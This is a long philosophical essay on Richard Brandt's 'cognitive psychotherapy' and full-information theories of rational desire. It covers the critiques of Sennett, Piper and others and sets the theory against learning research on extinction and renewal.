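# Testing desires against the facts: Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and full-information accounts of rational desire

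## What it means to test a desire against the facts

In moral philosophy, a full-information account is a theory on which a person's good, or the rationality of their desires, depends on what they would want if fully informed. The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed one of the most detailed theories of a related kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In the procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly and vividly confronts their desires with the available facts and sees which desires remain. This is not the clinical treatment of similar name. Philosophers and economists still argue about whether any such test can work and why anyone should care about the result.

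Desires are worth testing because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the case of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart. Unknown to her, they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy and fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. People can also lack a desire for something they would love, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that people's preferences often depend on how someone frames the options, that they sometimes run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that people can adapt to their circumstances until they prefer what harms them.

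Subjectivists hold that something is good for a person because of that person's own attitudes, so they resist the conclusion that health or friendship is good for people whether they want it or not. Many non-subjectivists would treat a well-informed person's preferences as evidence of what is good for that person. For subjectivists, as Sobel explains, the right sort of desire is more than evidence, because it is what makes the thing good for the person.

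So a subjectivist who admits that the woman's actual desire is a bad guide has to say which of her other desires ground what is good for her. The usual answer is the desires she would have after idealization, a hypothetical improvement of her information, imagination or reasoning. The information has to be free of value judgements. If it included "this marriage would be bad for you", the theorist would be assuming what the theory is supposed to explain. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) therefore states the informed version of the theory in terms of non-evaluative facts.

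### Intrinsic and instrumental desires

In an example of Heathwood's, someone wants it to snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming up. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so getting what she wanted does her no good. Her desire was instrumental, meaning that she wanted snow as a means to something else. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes a test for telling the two apart from a paper Brandt wrote in 1969–70. The test is whether the desire persists when the person puts all thoughts about the probable consequences out of mind.

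People often correct their instrumental desires when they learn new facts. Loeb (1995) gives three examples in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. He is thirsty and wants to drink what is in a glass, until he learns that it is poison. He wants to see a certain man hanged, until he learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. He wants to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard, but the desire weakens when he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case a more basic desire can remain unchanged. He is still thirsty, still wants the accused to hang, and still wants money.

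Few people dispute that facts influence instrumental desires. Sennett says the point needs little argument, and he cites Stuart Rosenbaum's view that an instrumental desire is simply a belief that pursuing one thing will satisfy a desire for another. If Rosenbaum is right, correcting an instrumental desire just means correcting that belief.

The dispute starts with the claim that facts can correct intrinsic desires too. Suppose a man wants fame for its own sake. He spends a long time picturing what fame is like, and the desire fades. His beliefs about means haven't changed, and his earlier desire involved no contradiction. He could have learned all the same facts and gone on wanting fame. According to an old argument, two people with different ultimate values can take in any amount of evidence and each keep their own values without any failure of reason. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*,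 defends a version of the test but concedes part of this argument. He allows that when a desire shifts to fit a belief, the shift may be "merely psychological", required by neither reason nor logic. He replies that a naturalistic theory of value starts from psychological facts of just this sort.

Clear examples of a fact correcting an intrinsic desire are surprisingly hard to find. The marriage case is doubtful. If the woman wanted a happy life and thought this marriage would give her one, she was mistaken only about the means. Sobel discusses a similar proposal by Donald Hubin, which is to consider only the intrinsic desires people actually have and to treat disappointment as a sign that the person never intrinsically desired the thing in question. By the same reasoning, the person who would love pineapple already wanted pleasant tastes.

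Heathwood has another way of avoiding idealization. In his example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. His desire for the pie is intrinsic, so a theory that counts only intrinsic desires still counts it. The standard response is that he would lose the desire if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood replies that the slice is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because eating it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. This account does not depend on what a hypothetical, informed version of the man would want, which matters because he might still want the pie.

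That seems right about the pie, but Henry Sidgwick had already noticed in *Methods of Ethics* that a desire can mislead in two ways. A man may drink champagne that is sure to disagree with him, having foreseen the after-effects but not "fore-felt" them. Or, effects aside, the thing itself may disappoint, like a "Dead Sea apple" that is dust and ashes in the eating. Heathwood's reply deals with the champagne but may not deal with the apple, where the person pictured the thing wrongly. Hubin's proposal can handle the apple if the person was after something further all along, such as enjoyment. That is plausible for food. But when a man wants fame for its own sake, and says so, the further aim begins to look like one the theorist has invented for him. The test has a distinct use for desires like his.

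### The general form of the test

Without any particular author's details, the test looks like this:

> Person S has reason to keep desire D only if S would have D after taking in facts F in manner M.

If S would still have D, the desire survives. The claim is about what would happen, so nobody has to go through the process. In the marriage case, S is the woman and D is her desire to marry her sweetheart. Almost everything else in the formula is open to argument.

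The test must specify which facts go into F, whether everything true about the two of them or only what somebody could find out beforehand. It must also specify the manner M in which she considers those facts. She might read a report that couples like them tend to separate, or she might imagine in detail a wet Sunday in the ninth year of the marriage. The formula doesn't specify how her desire would change, whether she would give it up for a reason or it would just wear away, as a fear might. The test also needs an output rule to get from "the desire is gone" to a verdict such as "the desire was irrational" or "this marriage would not be good for her". Finally, the verdict's authority needs explaining. The woman at the altar has been through none of this and still wants to marry him, so someone has to explain why the preferences of a person she has never been should carry any weight with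 her.

F becomes very large for bigger decisions. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between a religious and a secular life, or a life in the arts and a life in business. To compare them, a person would have to weigh the loves, hates, pleasures and pains of the different people they would become. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) says the theories Rosati attacks require a person to comprehend the ways their life might go "both intellectually and imaginatively".

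Some defenders set a less demanding standard. Fumagalli distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the options in front of them. He considers the ideal version untenable and defends the informed one, where the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. He also requires some consistency among the preferences, since someone who knows the facts may still have circular preferences. However, the informed version is vague about when a person knows enough.

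The formula is also weaker than most of the theories built on it, because it gives only a necessary condition for keeping a desire one already has. It does not cover the pineapple case, in which the facts would produce a new desire. Brandt's definition of a rational desire does cover such cases, since it includes desires that the process would produce as well as those that would survive it. Nor does the formula account for a desire that survives at half its former strength, although the change in strength may be all that matters to someone choosing between two things they want.

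### Who idealizes what

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not just in amount. He proposed comparing two pleasures by consulting people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, that one is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. To find choosers better acquainted with the options, Mill turns to other, real people.

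Sobel credits Mill with rejecting the view that a person's good is pleasure, or any other particular end, and appealing to the judges' preference instead. This reading is generous, since in the same chapter Mill describes pleasure and freedom from pain as the only things desirable as ends, and he brings in the judges to rank pleasures. But one can use the procedure without accepting hedonism, as later writers roughly did.

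Mill also faced a difficulty that has persisted since. Some people who have known the higher pleasures sink into the lower ones. He disqualifies them as judges because, he says, the capacity for nobler feelings is a "very tender plant" and theirs has died. If he is right, experience of both pleasures is not enough to make someone a competent judge. The judge must still be able to enjoy both, and somebody has to decide who meets that condition.

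Sidgwick applies the test to a single person, considering only what a man desires for himself and for its own sake. He identifies a thing's goodness with how strongly the man would desire it if he thought he could get it by his own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Sidgwick includes the condition about getting it because prudent people stop longing for things they cannot get by their own action, such as fine weather or great wealth, without thinking them any less good.

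This covers a single object of desire, but to define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick has to bring in consequences. He argues that a man can fail to act for his good and still never regret it, because some conduct damages his desires, so that he ends up content with less and dies having lived "the life of a contented pig". Sidgwick therefore defines a man's good on the whole from the standpoint of the present, as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. This definition has an ideal element, he says, but contains only actual or hypothetical facts and no judgement of value. He finds it intelligible and admissible but does not settle on it, because he thinks it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's good on the whole carries a dictate of reason with it.

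Later writers kept the idea but idealized different things. In a passage from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Heathwood quotes, John Rawls idealizes deliberation about a whole life. On his view, a person's good depends on the plan they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what carrying out the plan would be like. Brandt idealizes a person's exposure to information by having them go over the available information, and only that, vividly and often. Railton gives the person full knowledge, full powers of imagination and flawless means–end reasoning, and then consults this idealized self about what the actual self should want. David Lewis, as Sobel reports him, requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Michael Smith writes about reasons for action more than about well-being, and Sobel tentatively suggests that Smith adds information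 to make the person more rational.

### Three uses of the test

Railton uses the test to define a person's good, meaning what is good for that person, which may differ from what is morally good. If someone would regret ever having pursued a want, had they known better, the want does not seem to him a reason to count its object as part of their good. He accepts that some people may be made in such a way that things others find repulsive are good for them. He would rather criticize such things as cruel or ugly than deny that they could benefit anyone.

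Brandt uses this test to define rational desire. In the early paper that Sennett quotes, an irrational desire is one that would not survive vivid awareness of propositions the person could know, and a rational desire is any desire that is not irrational. Brandt also proposed that "rationally desired" could serve the purpose philosophers had wanted the word "good" to serve, so he closely links what is rational to desire with what is good. The two can differ, though. Sobel notes that theories of well-being have traditionally left room for informed self-sacrifice. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing exactly what she will lose, may have a desire that no further facts would change, but it does not follow that the operation is good for her.

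Someone might also use the test after a discovery, to choose which values to keep. A man who has spent thirty years trying to please a god, and then stops believing that the god exists, has to decide what to do about the fasting, the charity and the sense of being watched. The woman in the marriage case can take in more facts about her sweetheart, but it is not obvious what this man should picture vividly, since he no longer believes in the god he wanted to please.

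## Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, step by step

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt asks what it is rational for a person to do and to want, and what kind of moral system it would be rational for that person to support in their society. According to Langan's *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory*, a review published soon after the book, Brandt did not trust the usual philosophical methods of analysing moral language or organizing the moral intuitions shared within one culture. He relied instead on psychology, especially theories of motivation, learning and psychotherapy.

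Brandt starts with actions. Roughly, an action is rational if the person would still choose it, given their existing desires, with the relevant information vividly in mind. But someone can choose carefully and still be acting on a mistaken desire, so Brandt uses cognitive psychotherapy to test the desires as well.

Brandt applies cognitive psychotherapy only to intrinsic desires and aversions, which he calls "valences". Sennett finds the reason for this restriction unclear, but suggests that intrinsic desires are probably the hardest to change with facts, so a procedure that works on them should work on other desires too.

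### Available and relevant facts

The procedure does not require omniscience. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt's list of what a person may draw on: the accepted science of their day, factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. A desire can therefore be rational in one century and irrational in the next. In 1850, for example, very little available evidence would have counted against a desire for cigarettes.

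A person may not have seen all the publicly accessible evidence. Adrian Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt distinguishes objective from subjective rationality here. Something is objectively rational if it takes account of all the available and relevant information, and subjectively rational if it takes account of the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports at the time.

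Most available information has nothing to do with any given desire. Brandt counts a fact as relevant to a desire if thinking it over would affect that desire in particular. Bad news about a friend might make a man lose interest in everything for a month, but this would not make the news relevant to his wish for fame.

Piper calls this definition circular, because information counts as relevant if it changes the desire, and supposedly changes the desire if it is relevant. The definition seems harmless as a stipulation about the word "relevant", but it has an awkward result. In Piper's example, someone craves alcoholic oblivion, reads in a medical journal how alcohol damages the liver and shortens life, and craves it just as much afterwards. Brandt's definition makes these findings irrelevant to the craving, so nobody can criticize the drinker for failing to take relevant information seriously.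 Brandt could answer that one reading is too little to show that the findings are irrelevant, since they might affect the craving after fifty vivid repetitions. If they still had no effect, Piper's conclusion would follow.

### Why the person repeats the facts

Brandt demands repetition because of his view of how people acquire desires. Piper describes three ways. In classical conditioning, something neutral repeatedly appears with something pleasant until the person likes the neutral thing too. For example, a child whose grandmother always smelled of lavender may grow up liking lavender. In direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant is repeatedly paired with something unpleasant, and the person starts to shrink from the pleasant thing. People also generalize from one thing they have learned to like to similar things, and the closer the resemblance, the more they like them.

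People can unlearn desires by similar means, and Piper again lists three. Counterconditioning replaces the pleasant accompaniment with an unpleasant one. In inhibition, the desired thing repeatedly occurs without its old accompaniment until it no longer attracts the person. Learning theorists call this weakening of a learned response extinction. In discrimination, the person reminds themselves how the particular thing they like differs from similar things. Piper thinks discrimination matters most to Brandt's argument.

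In cognitive psychotherapy the person does all of this in thought. Going over the facts once would rarely be enough, just as meeting one friendly dog rarely cures a fear of dogs. Vividness matters because a faint, abstract thought is a poor substitute for an experience. Brandt also says that the facts must come up at an appropriate time, presumably because two thoughts can become linked or unlinked only when the person has both in mind together. For example, a smoker would do better to picture a cancer ward while reaching for a cigarette than while out on a walk.

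Nobody could do this perfectly. Brandt admits, in discussing choices between actions, that people cannot think of every feature of every option at once, or give them all equal attention. He concludes that they necessarily fall short of ideal rationality and should just do their best.

Brandt also rules out several methods that therapists use. The person must not change because of someone's prestige or evaluative language, to gain a reward or escape a punishment, or while in an artificially induced state such as relaxation. Sennett explains that Brandt thinks any of these could bring in other people's values. If a man stops wanting fame because a priest he reveres calls it vanity, the change may reflect the priest's values without showing whether the desire can withstand the facts. Langan reports that Brandt therefore calls the procedure "value-free reflection".

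Sennett doubts that Brandt can keep the facts and leave out the other techniques. Brandt took his evidence from therapies that work, and many of those combine facts with relaxation or self-induced hypnosis. One hypothesis is that they work because a relaxed person is more receptive to the information. If so, the success of the whole treatment does not show that facts alone would work.

He also asks why repetition, vividness and timing are allowed in the procedure. People forming beliefs do not normally need to hear a fact many times to appreciate it properly. Brandt's remarks about the limits of attention partly answer this, since someone who cannot hold twenty facts in mind at once has to take them in turn. But that does not explain why anyone should go through the same fact fifty times. The only reason to do so seems to be that it changes what people want, and reward and relaxation also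 change what people want.

Piper adds that the procedure is not free of values, because Brandt prizes thinking over feeling and intuition, and self-scrutiny over spontaneous self-expression. She doesn't hold this against him, since she thinks any rational discussion requires these preferences.

### Rational, irrational and good

Brandt's wording changed over ten years. In "Rational Desires" (1969–70), he asked only for vivid awareness of the facts. By 1972 he was using the name "cognitive psychotherapy". In a passage that Shope quotes in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (1978), Brandt says that people could "clean up" their desires by repeatedly bringing to mind, with full belief, the facts that would weaken or strengthen them. The 1979 definition, which Murphy (1999) quotes, counts a desire as rational if it "would survive or be produced by" careful cognitive psychotherapy.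 A desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts.

For Brandt, "rational" means only "not irrational", so every intrinsic desire is one or the other. Someone who lacks a rational desire need not be irrational. If one woman's love of sailing would survive the procedure and her sister has never cared for boats, neither is making a mistake.

Brandt proposes replacing "good" with "rationally desired". Sennett calls this a reforming definition, one that recommends a new and clearer use rather than reporting what people already mean by the word. The proposal has two parts. The first is that, in the uses that have mattered to philosophy, any identifiable point made by a sentence containing "good" could also be made by one containing "rationally desired". The second is that people can also use "rationally desired" to say useful things that they cannot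 say with "good". Brandt similarly replaces "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do". He thinks that "rational" both describes and recommends, so showing that a desire is rational amounts to recommending it.

Sennett objects to the phrase "identifiable point". If a point counts as identifiable only when someone can restate it in purely descriptive language, the first claim is true but trivial. If the phrase covers everything people mean by "good", Brandt must answer R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who argued that moral words have a prescriptive meaning that no description captures. Sennett notes that Brandt discusses Hare without refuting this idea, and that Brandt supports his claim with only two examples.

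Disagreement also seems to be a problem for Brandt's account. Suppose one person says that fame is good, meaning "I would want fame after cognitive psychotherapy", and another says that it isn't, meaning "I would not". Both may be right, so they have nothing to argue about. Brandt could interpret both claims as being about what everyone would want, but then "fame is good" becomes a broad and doubtful claim about human psychology.

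Brandt uses the same idea in his account of welfare. Murphy quotes him as saying that a state of affairs belongs to someone's welfare only if the person would want it if fully rational. Brandt thinks the moral code that rational people would choose should maximize welfare, and Langan reports that he understands welfare here as happiness, not the satisfaction of desires.

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

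Brandt describes four ways in which a desire can go wrong. The examples here are Piper's.

The first is false belief. Suppose a young man wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish to see him financially secure for life. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness and do not think it requires that much security. So far, his desire seems merely instrumental. It becomes a case for Brandt if he has wanted the career for so long that he now wants it for its own sake, and no longer because of his parents.

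A second group of desires comes from advertising or cultural prejudice, without any experience of the thing itself. For example, someone may look down on a low-prestige job that they would find satisfying.

Third, people generalize from untypical cases. Someone who was once bitten by a dog may assume that any dog is apt to bite, which is another false belief. In the more interesting case, the person knows that most dogs don't bite, but their aversion has spread to all dogs anyway.

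The fourth source is severe deprivation early in life. A powerless childhood may lead to a drive to accumulate power, a poor childhood to a drive to accumulate wealth, and a neglected childhood to a strong desire for recognition. The deprivation exaggerates a desire that would otherwise be ordinary.

Piper has two more examples in which the mistake lies in an association from infancy. A baby who connected condensed milk with being cared for might grow into an adult who craves it and neglects friendship and other sources of emotional support. A child whose parents punished play might become a joyless adult with an aversion to relaxation and humour. She says that, for Brandt, the craving rests on the mistaken assumption that milk and nurture are necessarily connected. But it may not rest on any assumption, since the adult may simply want the milk and have no opinion about its connection to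 nurture. Piper herself concludes that Brandt has confused conditioning with reasoning, and that his theory separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

### One desire from start to finish

Suppose a man wants fame for its own sake, and his parents noticed him only when he won something at school.

He first checks that the desire is intrinsic by setting aside everything that fame might bring, such as money and invitations, and finds that he still wants fame. Next he gathers the facts that might affect the desire. These could include good evidence about how famous people's lives go and how soon the public forgets most of them, and the history of his own desire. He leaves out his brother's opinion that fame is vulgar, because that is a value judgement. He does not ask a novelist he worships to talk him out of the desire, or promise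 himself a holiday if he stops caring.

Then, for weeks, whenever he catches himself picturing the applause, he goes through the facts in detail. He imagines strangers who recognize his face and interrupt his dinner, which replaces the pleasure with something unpleasant. He imagines a successful evening followed by the journey home to an otherwise unchanged life, so that the picture of fame keeps coming back without the affection he always connected with it. He also reminds himself that a clapping audience is very different from a mother who looks up when her son comes in.

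The desire is rational if it would persist and irrational if it would disappear. If it would shrink by half, Brandt can call it irrational to that extent. The man can skip those weeks, but then he has to predict how the desire would change.

It is hard to predict whether desires rooted in deprivation would fade when people reflected on where they came from, and Piper doubts that they would. Someone who grew up poor may think about it and feel prouder of having become rich. Or the desire may have become so much a part of the person's character that nothing will remove it. This is awkward for Brandt because he lists deprivation among the sources of mistake, yet severe experiences in early childhood seem likely to produce the desires that are hardest to remove.

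### Desires that would not fade

Brandt saw that some desires might resist cognitive psychotherapy because people had learned them so firmly at an early age. He wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational," an implication he called surprising but accepted.

Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He describes a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. Brandt's theory counts both desires as rational. It would also count as rational every desire of a fully psychotic adult on whom, Sennett says, cognitive methods have no effect. Brandt might reply that his theory is about people who function normally, but Sennett thinks many such people have at least one desire of the same type. He also rejects the reply that the alcoholic hasn't really appreciated the facts, because nothing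 supports it except the wish to save the theory.

Sennett is probably too quick with that last point. The alcoholic has suffered the consequences of drinking, but he may not have gone over them repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, so his case doesn't show that the desire would survive the procedure. Brandt also has separate standards for desires and for actions. The desire for a drink might be rational even though drinking was not, if the man would choose not to drink with his family and job vividly in mind. This distinction lets Brandt agree with Sennett that some of the behaviour is irrational, but not that the desire is, and Brandt concedes that desires of this kind exist.

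Sennett suggests adding a third class. Desires that cognitive psychotherapy alters would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it doesn't affect would be non-rational. The alcoholic's craving would then probably be non-rational, which sounds better than calling it rational. But a mother's love for her child might also be non-rational, if it were as strong before the procedure as after it. Sennett points out that, with a third class, there may be no rational desires at all, only some that are irrational to have and some that are not.

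Calling a desire "rational" matters even though Brandt means only "not irrational", because he wants "rationally desired" to replace "good" and to carry a recommendation. If an unshakeable craving for drink is rational, then drink is something good for the drinker to want. But the drinker's failure to respond to the facts does not seem to justify recommending drink.

The philosopher Norman Daniels, whose criticisms Sennett reports, finds the procedure too weak for a similar reason. It leaves some mistaken desires in place, yet Brandt rules out stronger methods such as drugs, treatment by an expert or behaviour modification through rewards and punishments. Daniels suggests an intermediate approach that would use more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. That would deal with the craving for drink, but someone would first have to identify the clearly mistaken desires. Brandt can't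 do this before the test without relying on the value judgements he wanted to exclude, and if these desires could be identified beforehand, there would be little need for the test.

Daniels also thinks that Brandt sets himself two requirements he cannot meet together: justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone, and a moral code must appeal to people's actual or rational desires. For example, a moral code can appeal to a resistant desire that persists only because of someone's upbringing, but it is hard to see how such a code rests on facts and logic alone.

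### Desires that might fade too easily

Piper raises the opposite worry. Almost every learned desire began with some accidental pairing, and almost every object of desire differs in some detail from the things the person first associated it with, so enough discrimination might weaken nearly any learned desire. Brandt saw this problem too, and he did not want to call virtually all learned desires irrational. In a passage that Piper quotes, he lists some of the desires at risk, including a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness.

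Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that going over the facts "would actually diminish it", not merely if it could conceivably do so. Piper replies that there is no distinction here, because "would" is as hypothetical as "could conceivably". That seems wrong. A wine glass could conceivably survive a fall from a roof, but it would break. Both claims are hypothetical, but only the claim that it would break describes what the glass is actually like.

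She has a better point about knowledge. If Brandt had meant what actually will happen when people go through the procedure, he could not have said in advance which desires were rational. He needs to do so later in the book, when he argues that benevolent desires are rational. But changing "will" to "would" doesn't give him any more evidence. He still needs a psychological theory good enough to predict that affection for one's mother would survive the procedure and a craving for condensed milk would not.

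His answer also makes a desire's rationality depend entirely on how tenacious the desire is. Suppose a man's liking for carols would fade after weeks of reminding himself that he learned them in a warm kitchen with presents on the way. Then the liking is irrational, while the alcoholic's craving, if nothing can weaken it, is rational, which is the opposite of what most people would say.

### What the desire survives for

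Piper traces these problems to an ambiguity that she also finds in Mill's test for higher pleasures. On what she calls the democratic interpretation, a pleasure is higher because the experienced judges choose it. On the elite interpretation, the judges choose it because their experience lets them recognize that it is higher. She thinks Mill took the elite view, whereas on Sobel's reading the judges' preference itself makes a pleasure higher.

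The same choice arises for desires. Either a desire is rational because it survives cognitive psychotherapy, for whatever reason, or it survives because the person recognizes that it is rational. Brandt took the first option. Suppose that two people go over the same facts and both keep their desire to live near their families, one because she sees that the facts support it and the other because the desire is a habit too old for any fact to change. On Brandt's view, both desires are rational.

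Shope objects that a desire might survive the procedure only because the facts would give the person a new ground for it. That wouldn't make the desire rational as the person has it now, when those facts have had no influence on it. Similarly, if someone holds a belief out of prejudice and later finds evidence for it, the belief was still a prejudice until then. Shope thinks definitions based on what would happen under other conditions are unsatisfactory for this kind of reason. He concludes only that rational desires are those that manifest rationality, or at least do not conflict with it, and admits that this is unexciting.

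According to Piper, the other interpretation would have required Brandt to explain what makes the content of a desire rational and what enables people to recognize this. It would also have brought him close to Thomas Nagel's view that recognizing a reason can move someone to act without any prior desire. Brandt denied this, insisting that belief alone never motivates anyone.

Piper thinks Brandt's own procedure already pushes him toward Nagel's position. A twenty-year-old badly wants to start smoking and knows that at sixty she will be terrified of lung cancer, but sixty seems too far away to worry about. If facts and logic extinguish her desire to smoke, she refrains because of facts and logic alone. Brandt can fairly reply that removing a motive is different from supplying one. Once the desire to smoke is gone, she needs no further motive for not smoking.

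Sennett raises the same issue by asking why cognitive psychotherapy should have a special status, since drugs, conditioning, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis can also change desires. A behaviourist could say that the success of conditioning shows that desires are conditioned responses, and someone who treats patients with drugs could say that the success of drugs shows that desires are states of neurons. With beliefs, we can favour evidence over drugs because evidence is part of the normal process of forming beliefs, while drugs that change beliefs do so by disrupting it. Brandt would need to show that facts are likewise part of the normal process of forming desires, and Sennett sees no readily available argument that weeks of vivid repetition do not also change desires by disruption.

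### Whether Brandt needs the procedure

One response is to drop the therapy and keep the rest of Brandt's theory. Noah Lemos, another critic whom Sennett quotes, remarked that Brandt did not need to mention cognitive psychotherapy if he only meant that rational people do not ignore the consequences of their actions. David Zimmerman, in *Why Richard Brandt Does Not Need Cognitive Psychotherapy* (2003), also argues that Brandt can do without it, and he thinks this helps theories that appeal to idealized preferences.

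Brandt's definition of 1969–70 gives some idea of how a theory without the therapy might look. Because it doesn't mention repetition or timing, a philosopher who went back to it would not have to explain why repetition is allowed and relaxation is not. The definition also wouldn't be threatened if psychologists changed their minds about conditioning. Brandt worried less about that possibility than his critics did. He believed that the generalizations he used were sound, and said that if they needed revision, his book would still show others how to use later theories in the same way. He continued to write about the subject, and Fehige and Wessels (1998) printed his paper "The Rational Criticism of Preferences" with Anna Kusser's reply, "Rational by Shock".

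Dropping the procedure, though, also means losing Brandt's explanation of how facts could change the desire of the man who wants fame for its own sake, who is not mistaken about means. Without that explanation, a philosopher who says the man would stop wanting fame if he were vividly aware of the facts is only guessing. If the man says he has thought about fame for years and still wants it, that is some evidence that the guess is wrong.

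## What learning research shows about facts removing desires

Psychologists can test Brandt's claim that people can undo learned associations by going over the facts in thought. Sennett reports that Norman Daniels suspected early on that the classical learning theory in Brandt's book was "only a fragment of an adequate learning theory", and that Daniels noted how little effort Brandt had made to connect it with newer work in cognitive psychology. Later research has mostly supported Daniels.

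Hubin describes the kind of desire that association might produce. A woman has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Hubin counts this desire as basic, or intrinsic, even though it began with the drink, because he classifies desires by how they relate to a person's present beliefs and desires. According to the theory Brandt used, if the taps kept running dry, she would gradually stop wanting to turn them on. In cognitive psychotherapy, she would have to get this effect by picturing dry taps or reminding herself how a tap differs from a drink.

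### Extinction as unlearning

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published one of the best-known models of associative learning in 1972. In simplified form, V is the strength of the woman's association between taps and drinks. The number λ is the strength that the actual outcome would support, which is 1 if a drink follows and 0 if it doesn't. Each time she turns on a tap, V moves a fixed fraction k of the way towards λ:

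> new V = V + k(λ − V)

If V starts at 1 and k is 0.2, ten dry taps bring V down to about 0.11, and more dry taps bring it closer to zero. In this model, extinction erases what she learned, leaving her in the same state as someone who never connected taps with drinks, so nothing remains that could bring the desire back.

According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept that this prediction, which would suit Brandt very well, is wrong. The paper describes it as the main weakness of the model and of many similar ones.

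### How extinguished responses return

Bouton (2002) reviews the evidence in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*. In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly give a rat a shock after a tone until it fears the tone. They then play the tone alone until the fear disappears. Researchers have found several ways to bring the fear back, which suggests that playing the tone alone doesn't erase the original learning.

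Ivan Pavlov discovered that an extinguished response can return after a delay, an effect known as spontaneous recovery. In experiments in Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay can be as strong as it was at the end of training, though usually not on the second test. Fear can also return if the rat receives a few shocks without the tone, an effect called reinstatement. When the rat next hears the tone, often a day later, it is afraid again.

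Renewal matters most for Brandt. If a rat learns the fear in one chamber and loses it in another, the fear usually returns when researchers put the rat back in the first chamber. It can also return, though less strongly, in a third chamber that the rat has never connected with shocks, so leaving the place where extinction happened can be enough to bring the fear back.

More repetition doesn't prevent renewal. In one experiment that Bouton describes, rats had eight trials with the shock and then 84 without it. Their fear was gone after about 20 of those 84, but it still came back in the original chamber. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and that 100 trials prevented it no better than 20 did. Brandt relied on repetition to make facts effective, but these results suggest that repetition may stop helping long before the original learning is gone.

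The same thing happens with things animals want. Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham trained rats to press a lever for an intravenous mixture of heroin and cocaine. After ten sessions the lever stopped delivering the drug, and over the next 20 sessions the rats largely gave up pressing it. Some rats spent those 20 sessions in a different chamber. When they returned to the original chamber, they pressed about as often as they had when the drug first stopped, although the lever still delivered nothing.

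Bouton concludes that extinction adds new learning to the original learning. The tone becomes ambiguous, like the word "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The animal uses its surroundings to tell which meaning applies, and the later learning depends on them more than the earlier learning does. In a later review, *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) conclude much the same, that extinction depends mainly on new inhibitory learning and that the original learning remains.

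Counterconditioning, which Brandt's theory also allows, doesn't seem to erase the first association either. Rats that learn to associate a tone with shock and then with food fear the tone again after a few more shocks. Keller, Hennings and Dunsmoor (2019), in *Behavioral and neural processes in counterconditioning*, likewise describe the technique as interfering with the original response without erasing it.

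People show renewal too. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* describes it as a prime example of "the persistence of expectations in the face of disconfirming information". But it doesn't always happen. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* followed 98 people whose problem behaviour had decreased during treatment, to see whether it returned when the setting, the task or the person working with them changed. It returned after about 25% of these changes by one criterion and about 40% by another, so the improvement usually carried over.

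### What successful therapy shows

Brandt's evidence came largely from therapies that change people's behaviour. He held that what people do always depends on their desires at the time, so he inferred that a therapy that changed their behaviour had also changed their desires. The drug experiment suggests a problem with this reasoning, because anyone who watched the rats only in the second chamber might have concluded that they had permanently stopped wanting the drug.

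Brandt could reply that they had stopped wanting it while they were there. In a passage Sennett quotes, Brandt defines wanting something at a particular time as being in a certain "central motive state" at that time. A leftover memory is not a motive, just as a man who feels calm around dogs does not fear them merely because his old fear might return. This reply seems fair, but it implies that desires come and go with the surroundings, so the claim that a desire would not survive is incomplete unless we specify where and when.

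Exposure therapy looks like better evidence for Brandt, because patients discover that what they feared does not happen. Many researchers once explained its success by habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. According to *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, habituation explains surprisingly little about why patients improve or why fears return. The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues developed an alternative, the inhibitory-learning account, on which patients learn that the feared thing is safe without losing the memory that it is dangerous. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* uses the same idea to explain why patients' new sense of safety is so fragile.

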